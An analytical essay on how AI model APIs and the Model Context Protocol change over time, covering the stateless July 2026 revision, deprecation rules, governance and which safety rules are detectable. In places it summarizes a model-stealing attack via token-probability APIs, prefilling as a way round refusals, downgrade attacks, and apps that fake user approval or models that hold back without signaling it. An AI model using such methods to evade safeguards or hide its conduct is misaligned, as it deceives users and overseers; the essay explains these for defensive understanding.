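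The promise is limited because each model also has its own rules. A request that disables the model's reasoning step can work on Claude Opus 5 and fail on Opus 5.5, even with the same version date. Developers can avoid this by staying with the old model, but only until Anthropic retires it. Anthropic gave two months' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 30 September to 30 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

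Because suppliers retire old models, developers have to change the model's name in their programs every year or so, and a supplier can attach new rules to the new name. The designers of IPv6 had no such routine change to attach new rules to. Each move also gives developers a chance to switch suppliers, since they are already editing and testing code. OpenAI suggests asking Codex to do the migration, which reduces the work of moving to OpenAI's next model and probably to a rival's.

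### What converters lose

If the makers of the hiking app want to keep their Chat Completions code but use a model that answers through Responses, they can use a converter. It can rename "messages" to "input", forward the request, find the text in the returned list of items and put it where the app expects it. According to TanStack, LiteLLM, a gateway that companies run themselves, connects to more than 100 suppliers through one Chat Completions address.

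For plain text this loses almost nothing, so t in the worked example is close to 1. It falls as an app uses more of a supplier's special features, such as compaction, which summarizes the older part of a long conversation so that the rest fits within the model's limit. The shared format has no place for the summary, so LiteLLM puts it in a field called "provider_specific_fields", according to *Day 0 Support*, its guide to using Claude Opus 4.6. An app that reads this field gets the feature, but its code then depends on one supplier again. Compaction was also unavailable through Amazon Bedrock, although Bedrock offered the same model.

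Routing services, which pick a model for each request, can lose a model's reasoning when they switch models partway through a conversation. A router might send a hard question to an expensive model and the follow-up to a cheap one. Anthropic returns a model's reasoning as encrypted "thinking blocks", which the app sends back on the next turn so that the model can build on them. If the conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5, the API drops the earlier model's blocks. The request still succeeds, so the app may get a worse answer without any error to explain it.

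### Fields restricted for security

OpenAI and other suppliers used to return the probabilities of a model's most likely next tokens, and let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Researchers used both features widely. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that replies from such an API could reveal part of the model. The attack recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

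Carlini and colleagues warned every supplier they knew was vulnerable, and published only after defenses were in place. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. These restrictions also affect people who use the fields for ordinary purposes, such as limiting a reply to a fixed vocabulary. The researchers therefore suggested narrower measures, including not allowing both fields in one request. OpenAI had done something similar in 2023, when it stopped developers from combining token probabilities with a setting that repeats the prompt, but still allowed each alone.

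GPT-6 Astra returns no token probabilities. OpenAI gives no reason in its changelog, so this may or may not be a further security measure.

In 2026, Anthropic stopped letting developers edit the earlier part of a conversation and still send back the thinking blocks that followed it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if anything before a block has changed. Anthropic introduced the restriction to hinder distillation, the training of one model on another's output. It says that people do this without authorization on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models may lack safeguards against misuse.

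Developers had to adapt only if their programs rewrote earlier turns, for example to shorten a long conversation or change an agent's tools. Anthropic provided other ways to do both. Developers who need more time to adapt can have the affected blocks removed instead, though this can make the model produce many more tokens.

Anthropic introduced the check in stages. On four models, it applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where Anthropic saw the most abuse. On Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, it applied to everyone. Customers with older accounts were therefore affected only if they switched to a new model.

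In October Anthropic also restricted the tool that fetches web pages in its managed agent service. An agent can now open an address only if it has already appeared in certain places in the session, such as a user's message or a search result. This reduces the risk that an agent will leak private data. Developers who kept addresses in the agent's standing instructions now have to send them in a user's message instead.

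### The removal of pre-written openings

Claude's API used to let developers write the opening of a reply for Claude to continue. A developer who wanted structured data could start the reply with a bracket. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called this a "powerful technique". Anthropic's newer models, beginning with the Claude 4.6 models in 2026, reject any request that ends with such an opening.

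Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* explains the removal by saying that models now follow instructions well enough that most uses no longer require the feature. One of the uses it lists was avoiding unnecessary refusals, and a feature that does that might also get around necessary ones. The removal could therefore have a safety benefit, but safety is not the reason Anthropic gives.

The change was still disruptive. The agent framework Agno had to add a workaround for Claude on four access routes, and its release note, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), mentions earlier silent failures and malformed requests. Agno now adds a user message after the opening, which avoids the error, but the model no longer continues the same reply. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported in *Bug* that sessions ran normally for a while and then crashed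 with this error. The user had probably never heard of pre-written openings and could only wait for Google to change the tool.

Earlier Claude models still accept the openings. Anthropic applied the new rule only to new models, as it did with the check on thinking blocks, so programs that used the older models kept working.

### Whether models resist a new format

Models could also make change harder. Before a request reaches the model, the server converts it into one long text, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and the supplier has trained the model on text in this layout. If a model works much worse with any other layout, changing the layout means more training.

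This does little to make the public interface harder to change, because the server translates between the two. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna through both Chat Completions and Responses, so one model can evidently work with two interfaces.

Tools are a harder case because their names and inputs reach the model. Anthropic publishes dated versions of the tool Claude uses to operate a computer screen. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's own API rejects the November 2025 version and requires the one from August 2026, but Amazon Bedrock still accepts the older version for the same model. Unless Amazon's servers translate the older version into the newer one, the rejection is Anthropic's choice rather than a limit of the model, though the model may still use the newer version better.

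Vaughan reports second-hand that Codex scored higher on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, after it moved to Responses. If so, the interface can affect how well a model works. But the result would be a reason to leave the old format, and better handling of the conversation could explain it as easily as training could.

Other evidence suggests that models are becoming less tied to particular formats. Anthropic tells developers that its newer models can reliably follow complex layouts when asked, and agents routinely use MCP tools whose descriptions they have probably never seen. Any such dependence is probably strongest for the few tools that a supplier trains on heavily, such as screen control. A direct test would compare one model's performance on the same tasks using the tool format it was trained on and an unfamiliar one.

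## The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol

MCP's maintainers changed the protocol itself, whereas OpenAI had changed its model API mostly by adding new interfaces beside the old one. The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removed the exchange that opened every connection, and with it the sessions that many remote servers relied on. Developers were then downloading the main SDKs close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The revision was the largest since launch, and a program that supports only the new rules cannot communicate with one that supports only the old ones. That makes it the best test so far of whether anyone can change an AI protocol in wide use.

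### Sessions and the opening handshake

Under the previous revision, from November 2025, the hiking app could not simply ask a remote weather server for a forecast. It first had to send a message called "initialize", giving the revision it used, the optional features it supported and its own name. The server answered with the same details about itself, and the app confirmed. Engineers call an opening exchange like this a handshake. The server could also issue a session ID, which the app then had to attach to every later request. In simplified form, the app sent:

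```
{
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
    "capabilities": {},
    "clientInfo": {"name": "hiking-app", "version": "1.0"}
  }
}
```

and then, once it had the server's reply:

```
Mcp-Session-Id: 7c20-e5

{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": {"place": "Mount Kenya", "day": "tomorrow"}
  }
}
```

The handshake was compulsory, but the Agentic AI Foundation points out that session IDs were always the server's choice.

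This design suited MCP's early days, when most people ran servers on their own computers. A local server has one client and stops when the client does, so storing information about the client takes almost no resources. Nate Barbettini, a founder of the gateway company Arcade.dev and a contributor to MCP, explains in TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* that the early design drew heavily on the Language Server Protocol, which links code editors to programming tools on the same machine.

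### Why sessions failed at scale

Suppose the weather service becomes popular and its operator runs three copies of the server behind a load balancer, a program that spreads incoming requests among them. The hiking app completes its handshake with one copy, which keeps the session in its own memory. If the load balancer sends the next request to a different copy, that copy has no record of the session and returns an error.

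The operator could tell the load balancer to send every request from the same client to the same copy, which is called sticky routing. But a copy added during a rush would then take only new clients, leaving the existing copies crowded. Toniato (2026), in *The age of stateless MCP*, adds that updating the software could shut down the copy that held a client's session and force the client to start over. Alternatively, all three copies could share a database of sessions and check it on every request, but this is slower and costs money. Google (2026) reports that its teams "hit a hard wall" with sessions when they deployed MCP servers across the company's cloud.

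Most sessions also served no purpose. Shaun Smith, an MCP maintainer at Hugging Face, reports in *Connecting Context* (2026) that tool calls made up about 1% of the traffic to the company's MCP server. Only 2% of handshakes led to a session with more than one tool call, and a server gains little from remembering a client that never makes a second call. These figures come from one operator, so other servers may see a different mix.

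To ask the user a question during a call, such as whether to confirm an action, a server had to hold the connection open and keep track of the unfinished call until the answer came back. Supabase's head of product says in the release announcement that the database company could not easily support such questions because it ran its MCP server without sessions.

### The same call in one request

Under the July revision, the hiking app sends one request:

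```
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_forecast

{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_forecast",
    "arguments": {"place": "Mount Kenya", "day": "tomorrow"},
    "_meta": {
      "protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "clientCapabilities": {},
      "clientInfo": {"name": "hiking-app", "version": "1.0"}
    }
  }
}
```

Every request now carries the details from the handshake in "_meta" (the real field names are longer), so any of the three copies can answer. Engineers call such a protocol stateless because the server doesn't need to remember earlier messages to understand the current one. To find out what the server can do before calling a tool, the app can use the new method "server/discover", which servers must support but clients don't have to use.

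A service can still remember things between calls. If the hiker starts to book a mountain hut, the server can return a booking number in the tool's answer, and the model passes the number back when it calls the next tool. The old session ID was in a header that the model never saw. In their Model Context Protocol post on the release candidate, the maintainers argue that the new way often works better, because a model can pass the number from one tool to another and reason about it. But the model can also lose the number or copy it wrongly, and the server has to check that whoever presents it is entitled to use it.

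A server can now send the user a question without keeping a connection open. It ends its reply with the question and an encoded record of its progress. The app shows the user the question, then repeats the original call with the answer and the record attached, and any copy of the server can continue from there. Because the record passes through the app, Toniato warns that servers must treat it as untrusted. His company, Manufact, added protection against tampering to its MCP framework, mcp-use.

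Under the redesign, a client whose connection breaks in the middle of a reply can no longer reconnect and collect what it missed. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the request is now lost and the client must send it again as a new one. If the hut booking had gone through just before the connection broke, a second request might book a second bed unless the server guards against it. Developers who had used Tasks, an experimental feature for long jobs added only in November 2025, had to rewrite their code because the maintainers redesigned Tasks and moved it into an optional extension. The new version of Tasks no longer has a method for listing tasks because, without sessions, a server could not safely tell which tasks a client should see.

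### From plan to release in seven months

The maintainers published their plan on 19 December 2025, in *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports* (2025). They hoped to settle the proposals by the end of March and release the revision in June. On 21 May they locked a release candidate, a version they would change only to fix problems, and allowed ten weeks for testing. About four weeks before the test period ended, they released trial versions of the SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Go and C#. These were the four SDKs in Tier 1, the project's highest grade of official SDK, which are expected to support a new revision within the test period. The maintainers published the final text on 28 July, about a month later than first estimated, and all four SDKs supported it that day.

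Nothing stopped working on 28 July. The date was the opposite of the ARPANET's flag day, since it marked the start of coexistence between two versions. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the trial SDKs promised that existing clients and servers would keep running and explained how the two would meet. A new client tries the new method and, if the server turns out to be older, falls back to the handshake. Servers differ by SDK:

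| SDK | What a remote server does after the upgrade |
|---|---|
| Python | Answers both revisions at the same address |
| TypeScript | Keeps to the old revision until the developer turns on the new one, then can answer both |
| Go | Keeps to the old revision until the developer turns on the new one |
| C# | Uses the new stateless mode by default |

In a migration guide, the Agentic AI Foundation recommends that organisations upgrade their clients first if they control both the clients and the servers. Few organisations control both, so a server often has to support both the old and new revisions for a while.

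At the same time, the Python and TypeScript SDKs moved to version 2, which renamed parts of the libraries and broke code written for version 1. The Python SDK's maintainers warned people who publish software built on it to exclude version 2 explicitly, because their users might otherwise receive it automatically. Real Python (2026) called the month the most disruptive since MCP's launch. The TypeScript team promised at least six more months of fixes for version 1 and was still issuing them in the autumn, alongside version 2.4 (Releasebot, *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

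Falling back to an older version can weaken security, as the POODLE attack on browsers showed. MCP clients also fall back, and a badly written one might misinterpret a timeout or a rejected login as a sign that the server is old. It would then use the old handshake and skip any check that only the new revision requires. Toniato tells developers to test for this mistake. Encryption makes it much harder for an outsider to fake such a failure than it was with TLS, because the TLS version was chosen before encryption began.

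### Announcements and measurements

Large companies announced support almost at once. GitHub (2026) switched its server five days before the final release. In *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, the Agentic AI Foundation lists Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Netlify among the supporters and concludes that the ecosystem adopted the revision "almost immediately". But the foundation hosts MCP, and most of its list consists of companies describing their own products. Their announcements show that the revision is available but are little evidence of how many customers use it. Even Anthropic, where MCP began, described its support on release day as still "being rolled out" across Claude.

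Toniato gives measurements of something narrower, the mcp-use framework. Version 2 handled a median of 10,982 operations per second, compared with 8,615 for version 1, and started in 68 milliseconds instead of 152. He ran both on a single machine and says the figures do not predict how a live service will perform. Manufact had also rewritten the whole framework, so some of the gain presumably came from the new code rather than the new protocol.

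In *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), the foundation reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August reached 98 times their January level, after more than doubling in a month. Daily MCP users at the hosting company Railway grew by more than 500% between July and August. These figures cover all revisions of the protocol, not only July's. The foundation links ChatGPT's growth to OpenAI's work on helping people find and use connected tools.

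Nobody appears to have published a count of the servers or clients still on older revisions. Hugging Face's public list of the clients that contact its server, evalstate's *mcp-clients*, left out the protocol version. The *MCP Registry Census* tracks the official public list of servers every day but has no column for the revision. The internet scans in *Exposed by Design* took place in July, too early to show a migration. SDK downloads would be a poor substitute even if somebody split them by version, because a TypeScript server on version 2 of the SDK keeps using the old revision until its developer opts in.

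The new revision should make it easier to count the servers that support each revision, because a scanner could call "server/discover" on every public server and see which revisions it offers. The count would still omit servers on private networks, and it would not measure how many requests use each revision. The companies that run the big applications and gateways can see those numbers in their own traffic.

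### Why so many companies moved early

Operators who adopted the revision gained from it immediately, whereas early adopters of HTTPS and IPv6 had much less to gain. GitHub no longer writes to a database at every handshake or reads from it on every call. It also no longer has to open each request to find the values it needs for its logs and for spotting leaked passwords and keys, because those values are now in the headers. AWS's *MCP went stateless* tells Amazon's customers that they no longer need sticky sessions or shared session stores.

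The fallback also let operators move without waiting for anyone else. In the terms of the worked example, it was a nearly perfect converter, so a server that moved alone kept all its old clients. The revision was also a smaller change for servers than it sounds. Session IDs had been optional and many SDKs already offered a stateless setting, so some operators had been running without sessions for months. The July revision gave them features they had lacked, such as a way to ask questions in the middle of a call.

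Client developers had less to gain. Connecting takes fewer steps, but during the transition a client has to handle both revisions. Barbettini told TechTarget that companies with custom clients or agents face work that is "not trivial". Torsten Volk, an analyst at Omdia, expected little trouble, since both revisions can coexist and most server owners only need to rebuild with the new SDK. Both may be right, because Volk was mainly describing servers and Barbettini clients.

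The second reason for the speed is that the maintainers of four SDKs did most of the work. The registry listed 25,423 servers from 15,709 publishers on 28 August, and 14,063 of those publishers had only one server, so persuading them one by one would have taken years. GitHub could tell other server owners who use an SDK that they did not need to do anything to stay compatible. Google, which had pressed for the change and co-founded the working group that designed it, also maintains the Go SDK on which GitHub's server runs.

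A few applications probably also account for most of the calls to MCP servers, although nobody has published a total. According to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない* (2026), Claude alone was handling more than 1.2 billion MCP tool calls a month in early 2026. When Anthropic or OpenAI updates its client, every server owner can expect requests in the new form soon afterwards.

The July revision was an easy test in one respect, because the companies that had to do the work were largely the ones that benefited. It shows that a widely used AI protocol can still change quickly under those conditions. MCP has not yet been tested at this scale with a change that costs its adopters money and mainly protects other people.

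The transition is also unfinished. IPv6 showed that adding a new protocol is easier than removing the old one, and MCP has no date for removing the handshake from its software. The maintainers removed sessions and the handshake from the new revision outright, but old clients work because SDKs still accept them, and the maintainers have not decided how long SDKs must do so. Jim Mercer, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told TechTarget that companies have 12 months to convert, after which connections between old and new software could fail. That deadline looks too definite, because the 12 months apply to features that the specification marks as deprecated, not to those already removed.

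### The rules for retiring a feature

The maintainers said the stateless redesign had needed a "clean break" and that they did not intend breaking changes to become normal. In the same revision they adopted a policy for retiring features, first proposed as SEP-2596. Every significant change to MCP must be submitted as a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP).

The proposal lists several earlier cases that the maintainers had handled ad hoc. In March 2025 they added batching, which let a client put several requests into one message. They removed it 12 weeks later without a deprecation period, which gave developers using it too little notice. They had described HTTP+SSE, an early way of connecting to remote servers, as deprecated but gave no date for its removal, and developers asked in the project's forum when it would go. They had also labelled two settings "soft-deprecated", and it was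 unclear whether that differed from "deprecated". Meanwhile, some developers were supporting old features without knowing when they could stop. At a meeting in New York in March 2026, large companies called indefinite support for past versions "corrosive tech debt".

Under the policy, every feature is Active, Deprecated or Removed. "Feature" covers messages, connection methods and rules about how programs must behave. The maintainers may deprecate a feature if a newer one does the same job, if it creates a security, privacy or compatibility risk that they cannot fix in place, or if too few people use it to justify the trouble it causes. Each deprecation requires a proposal that gives the reason, explains how to migrate and sets a notice period of at least twelve months.

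The waiting period before a feature can be removed starts when the maintainers release the revision that first marks it as deprecated. On 28 July 2026 they deprecated three features, including Sampling, which lets a server ask the client's model for an answer. No revision released before 28 July 2027 can remove them. After that, the Core Maintainers, the group that votes on changes, decide whether to remove them. They can also leave a feature deprecated for as long as they like or restore it through another proposal. Removing a feature doesn't require a second proposal, although the May announcement of the release candidate said it would.

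HTTP+SSE got different treatment because developers had known about its deprecation for more than a year. The policy makes it eligible for removal after a three-month grace period, but the release announcement promised a year. It is safer for developers who still depend on it to plan for three months.

The Core Maintainers can shorten the notice to as little as ninety days for a feature that poses an active security risk. The flaw must have a published security advisory or documented attacks that exploit it, and there must be no way to reduce the risk while keeping the feature. Ninety days is a long time to leave a feature in place while attackers are using it, but the policy governs only the specification, so the makers of an SDK or an application could presumably switch the feature off sooner in their own software.

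The policy allows deprecation for lack of use although, in its words, "the project has no shared telemetry today", meaning no pooled data on which features people use. Until the project has such data, SDK maintainers will attest to how little a feature matters. MCP therefore cannot yet retire features according to their level of use, as Thaler preferred to do with old internet protocols.

Developers may also miss the warnings. Tier 1 SDKs must mark deprecated features in the code that developers see, and should show a warning when a program uses one. A developer who writes a client without an official SDK and doesn't read the changelog sees neither. A developer who rarely updates their SDK doesn't see them either. If each SDK version supports only the latest revision, that developer could update from a version that fully supports a feature to one that no longer has it. The authors propose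 that SDKs support every revision from at least the past twelve months, but they left that rule for a separate proposal.

### Who decides what MCP requires

Six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers steer the specification. They meet every two weeks to vote on proposals, which people outside the group may also write. According to the protocol's governance page, the Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint and remove Core Maintainers. The page compares them to a "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking title that open-source projects have long used for a founder with the last word. The document that defines the roles describes the Lead Maintainer role as a "lifetime appointment reserved for project founders".

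MCP's two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work at Anthropic. Soria Parra invented MCP with Justin Spahr-Summers, who now has emeritus status. In April 2026, Soria Parra announced that Delimarsky would join him as Lead Maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Delimarsky had previously worked at Microsoft and had led the November 2025 release.

If a Lead Maintainer leaves, the remaining one picks a successor. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) rejected elections because they could be slow and disruptive at a critical time. Only Lead Maintainers may propose a change to these rules, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve it after a comment period of at least five days. Soria Parra thought 30 days excessive. An outside body, the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects, must also approve amendments.

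Seats belong to individuals, who keep them if they change jobs, and the project says it wants to prevent any organisation from capturing it. But Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in MCP's leadership worked for one of the eight "platinum" members, the top tier of the Agentic AI Foundation. These are the same companies that founded or backed the foundation at its launch, and its charter allows no more than eight platinum members.

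The foundation controls the budget and decides which projects may join, while MCP's maintainers control the specification. Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Gold members, the next tier down, share one board seat, and the lower tiers have none. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the initial projects, can each veto amendments to the charter or an increase in the number of platinum members. Some people hold several roles, such as the MCP Lead Maintainer who chairs the technical committee.

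The IETF fills its senior posts very differently. It has no members, and anyone may join a working group. The groups decide by rough consensus, which they often gauge by asking people to hum. Each year it draws ten volunteers at random from its regular participants to form a Nominating Committee. One way to qualify is to have attended three of the last five meetings. The committee appoints people to the body that approves standards, the board that sets long-term technical direction and the company that runs the administration. Most of these leaders serve two-year terms.

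IETF participants can also remove their leaders. If 20 people who meet the same conditions sign a petition, the IETF forms a recall committee in the same way as the Nominating Committee, and three-quarters of its members can dismiss a leader. MCP's contributors have no such procedure.

The IETF still falls short of a model democracy. Companies pay engineers to take part full-time, officially as individuals, and critics describe this as corporate capture. Between 2010 and 2019, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of the drafts. Some non-profit organisations have found it hard to join the IETF's confrontational debates. A random draw among people who can attend three international meetings also favours those whose employers pay for the travel.

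Open-source projects can also be governed in ways other than by a founder for life or by lottery. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, has a lead maintainer with similar powers, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Active contributors to Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms.

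The argument for concentrated authority is that somebody must be able to make decisions that break other people's software. The maintainers took the stateless core, a set of six linked proposals, from a public plan to a finished revision in seven months. If the decision had required near-unanimity, any company with a large investment in sessions could have held out. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a small leadership might be useful, or even necessary, for adding security from the top down. The maintainers also have administrative control of the official SDKs and can demote one that persistently fails to flag deprecated features. The IETF, by contrast, publishes documents and depends on browser makers and others to implement them.

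It is hard to know how much of the speed came from this structure. The large companies already wanted the redesign, so an IETF working group might have moved quickly on it too. Much of the delay to TLS 1.3 came from equipment that blocked it after engineers had agreed on most of the design. A dispute among the eight companies would show more about what the lead maintainers' authority adds.

Bucknall and colleagues object that the two Lead Maintainers could steer MCP towards the models of their employer, Anthropic, block something that would help a competitor or refuse a security measure Anthropic disliked, and contributors would have no formal way to stop them. They do not claim that this has happened. The July revision is mild evidence against the concern, because Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, pushed for it and got it. But Google is also one of the eight platinum members, so its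 success doesn't show how the leadership would treat a request from a hospital, a privacy group or a small developer whose interests clash with those of the platinum members.

The specification has an open licence, so people who dislike a decision can copy it and develop it separately. But in the worked example, a developer who moved alone to a better interface gained nothing, and the companies that might fund a rival to MCP already support MCP through the foundation. Defenders of the current arrangement can argue that a young project needs firm leadership and can loosen it later. Bucknall and colleagues reply that only the foundation's three-year start-up rules have an end date, and that only the two Lead Maintainers may propose loosening the rest.

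## What counts as a safety requirement in an interface

MCP's maintainers can put any rule in the specification, but other people write the software and may ignore the rule. How much a rule protects anyone depends largely on whether the program at the other end of the connection can detect violations.

A safety requirement is a rule in an interface whose purpose is to prevent harm. Rules with other purposes can look the same. MCP requires each request to give the date of the revision the client uses, so that the client and server understand each other. It also requires servers to reject expired access tokens, which keeps strangers out of people's accounts. Some rules serve both purposes. For example, a request's headers must match its body, and gateways rely on this both to direct traffic and to block harmful tools.

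Safety requirements differ in strength. The message format enforces the strongest ones, either because the receiver rejects messages that break the rule or because the format has no place for them. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) lets a server ask the user a question only within its reply to a client's request, so the server cannot interrupt the user at other times.

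Other rules depend on a conformance suite, which is a set of automated tests of whether software follows a specification. Software that breaks one of these rules may work for years, but it will fail if somebody runs the tests. The weakest requirements are only advice, which developers can ignore without having their messages rejected or failing a test.

### Whether the other side can tell

A useful test of a safety requirement is whether the other party could tell from the messages alone that someone had broken it. If so, the receiver can reject the message or a conformance test can catch the fault. Otherwise, the requirement works only as advice, even if it is firmly worded.

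Proof of identity does well on this test. A protected MCP server requires an access token, a string that a login service issues after the user signs in. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the server to answer an invalid or expired token with an error, and to accept only tokens issued for that server, so a token for a weather service won't give access to a bank account. The server can detect a bad token as soon as it arrives. The client can check the server too, but only by deliberately sending a bad token, because a server that accepts any token would also accept the good ones.

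The protection has gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can accept requests without a token and not break any binding rule. A valid token also doesn't show whether its sender is the owner or a thief. The name a client sends with each request doesn't prove its identity either, since Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes the name as self-reported and advises against using it for security decisions.

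A user's approval is much harder to verify. Suppose the hiker asks the app to tidy up next month's plans, and the model decides to cancel a booking at a mountain hut. If the app doesn't ask the hiker to confirm, the hut's server receives the same request it would have received if the hiker had approved.

The server can ask the question itself through a feature called elicitation. The app shows the question and sends back one of three answers:

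```
{"action": "accept"}      the user agreed
{"action": "decline"}     the user refused
{"action": "cancel"}      the user closed the question
```

An app that returns "accept" without showing the user anything sends the same message as one that asked the user and got a yes. The question still helps, because an app can now bypass the user only by giving a false answer, whereas before its developer could simply forget to ask.

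For passwords, payments and similar secrets, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets a stronger requirement that the server send the user to a web page, so the secret never passes through the app. The server must also check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request. It then receives the click directly instead of a report of it. But an agent that can operate the user's browser might also be able to click.

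A tool's description of its own risks fails the test completely. MCP has four optional labels, called annotations, that a server can use to state whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If a tool marked as read-only deletes files, its reply can look the same as if it had only read them. A client must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless it trusts the server, and the server can't tell whether the client follows this rule.

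Model Context Protocol (2026) recounts that, during the original review of tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They also chose cautious defaults, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations may be destructive. Annotations are useful inside a company that runs both its servers and its clients, where nobody has much reason to mislabel a tool.

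A client can partly check whether a model signals its refusals. OpenAI's format has a "refusal" field, and Anthropic's API can give "refusal" as the reason a reply stopped. If the text of a reply declines the request but the signal is missing, the client can see the omission. If the model gives a poor answer without saying that it is holding back, the message looks like any other answer. The supplier also can't see what the client does after a refusal, so a supplier that wanted its refusals to be final could not tell whether an app had sent the same question to a competitor.

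Trace records let engineers follow one request through several programs, which can help them find out what instruction led to a harmful action. A client can attach an identifier to a tool call, and the server can pass it on to whatever it calls next. MCP fixes the names and format of the fields that carry the identifier, so a receiver can check whether it is malformed. But a client may leave the identifier out, and this check won't catch a false identifier in the right format.

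The robots.txt file shows that a visible breach may have no consequences. Website owners use it to list the pages that crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, should not visit. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and the IETF's 2022 standard states that its rules are not a form of access authorization. If a crawler gives its real name and requests a listed page, the owner can see the breach in the server's log, but the server normally sends the page anyway. The owner could make the server enforce the rule by blocking that crawler, but a crawler that poses as an ordinary browser would escape the block.

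### MUST, SHOULD and "must" in MCP's safety rules

MCP's specification follows the conventions of internet standards, in which "MUST" marks an absolute requirement and "SHOULD" marks something a developer may leave out for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The words have these meanings only in capitals.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and the pages on elicitation, authorization and HTTP contain most of the specific safety rules. The table applies the test to some of them:

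| Rule | Wording | Could the other side tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Server rejects invalid access tokens | MUST | Yes, by sending one |
| Server rejects web requests from an invalid origin | MUST | Yes, by sending one |
| Server never asks for a password in a form | MUST NOT | Yes, from the form |
| Client treats a tool's annotations as untrusted by default | MUST | No |
| Client shows the user which server is asking a question | MUST | No |
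| Client shows the full web address before the user agrees to open it | MUST | No |
| Client asks the user to confirm sensitive operations | SHOULD | No |
| Client shows the user a tool's inputs before sending them | SHOULD | No |
| Client logs tool use for audits | SHOULD | No |
| Server requires proof of identity | OPTIONAL | Yes, but leaving it out is allowed |

A strongly worded requirement isn't necessarily one whose violations are easy to detect. A client that hides which server is asking a question and a server that accepts an expired token both violate a MUST, but only the server's violation is visible in the messages.

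For tool calls, most of the specification's absolute requirements apply to servers, which must check inputs, control access, limit how often clients call a tool and sanitize what they return. The rules for clients are mostly SHOULDs, including the one most people would probably consider central, that there should always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call. The same page leaves the choice of user interface to each application. The maintainers may have had practical reasons for choosing SHOULD over MUST for human approval. Their post on annotations describes developers of autonomous agents who regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, and a MUST would have put those developers in breach of the specification.

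The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification uses sterner language. Users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", and host applications, the programs people use, must get consent before calling any tool. But the specification treats "must" as binding only when it is in capitals, and these principles use lower case. According to the overview, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", and developers are advised to build their own consent screens and access controls.

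Bucknall and colleagues object that this leaves developers and users responsible for safety. That is a fair description, and the burden on users is heavy. Few people could explain every operation an agent performs for them, and a rule that users must understand every operation gives developers nothing definite to build.

### Tests that a new rule must have

Programmers can interpret even a clear MUST differently. MCP's specification is in English, and each SDK's maintainers translate it into code. Tests that arrived late sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant SDKs behaved differently.

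SEP-2484, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal dated 27 March 2026, is meant to prevent this. Under its rule, a proposal that changes observable behavior cannot become final until someone has added a matching test to MCP's conformance suite. "Observable" has nearly the same meaning as in the test above. It covers whatever a program at the other end could detect in the messages, along with effects such as status codes and closed connections.

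Suppose a contributor proposes that servers must reject expired tokens and that clients should show a warning when this happens. The contributor's sponsor, who guides the proposal through review, has to make sure of the following:

1. A test sends an expired token to a server and checks that the server rejects it.
2. A separate file lists every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal. Beside each is either the check that covers it or the reason why there is none.
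3. The test passes on a working example of the change, which the contributor also has to supply.

The warning on the client's screen would go into the file as an exclusion, because messages don't show what a client displays. A proposal made up entirely of such rules would need no test. The testing requirement also exempts general advice on making software more secure.

An official SDK must pass every applicable test in the suite to be Tier 1 and 80% of them to be Tier 2, though violating a SHOULD produces only a warning. If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes precedence. Proposals that became final before tests were required don't need them, so older safety requirements may lack tests. Under the Model Context Protocol guidelines for proposals, SDKs don't need to support a change before it becomes final.

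This first applied to the July 2026 revision, according to Carleton (2026), the MCP maintainer who leads the testing work. Some of the tests simulate attacks, so the suite can find a server that accepts bad tokens, a fault that ordinary use would never reveal. The suite is open to anyone, and Carleton has also presented hosted tests for clients and servers already in use. But nobody has to run the tests, and a developer can still use an SDK with a perfect score to build an app that never asks the user anything.

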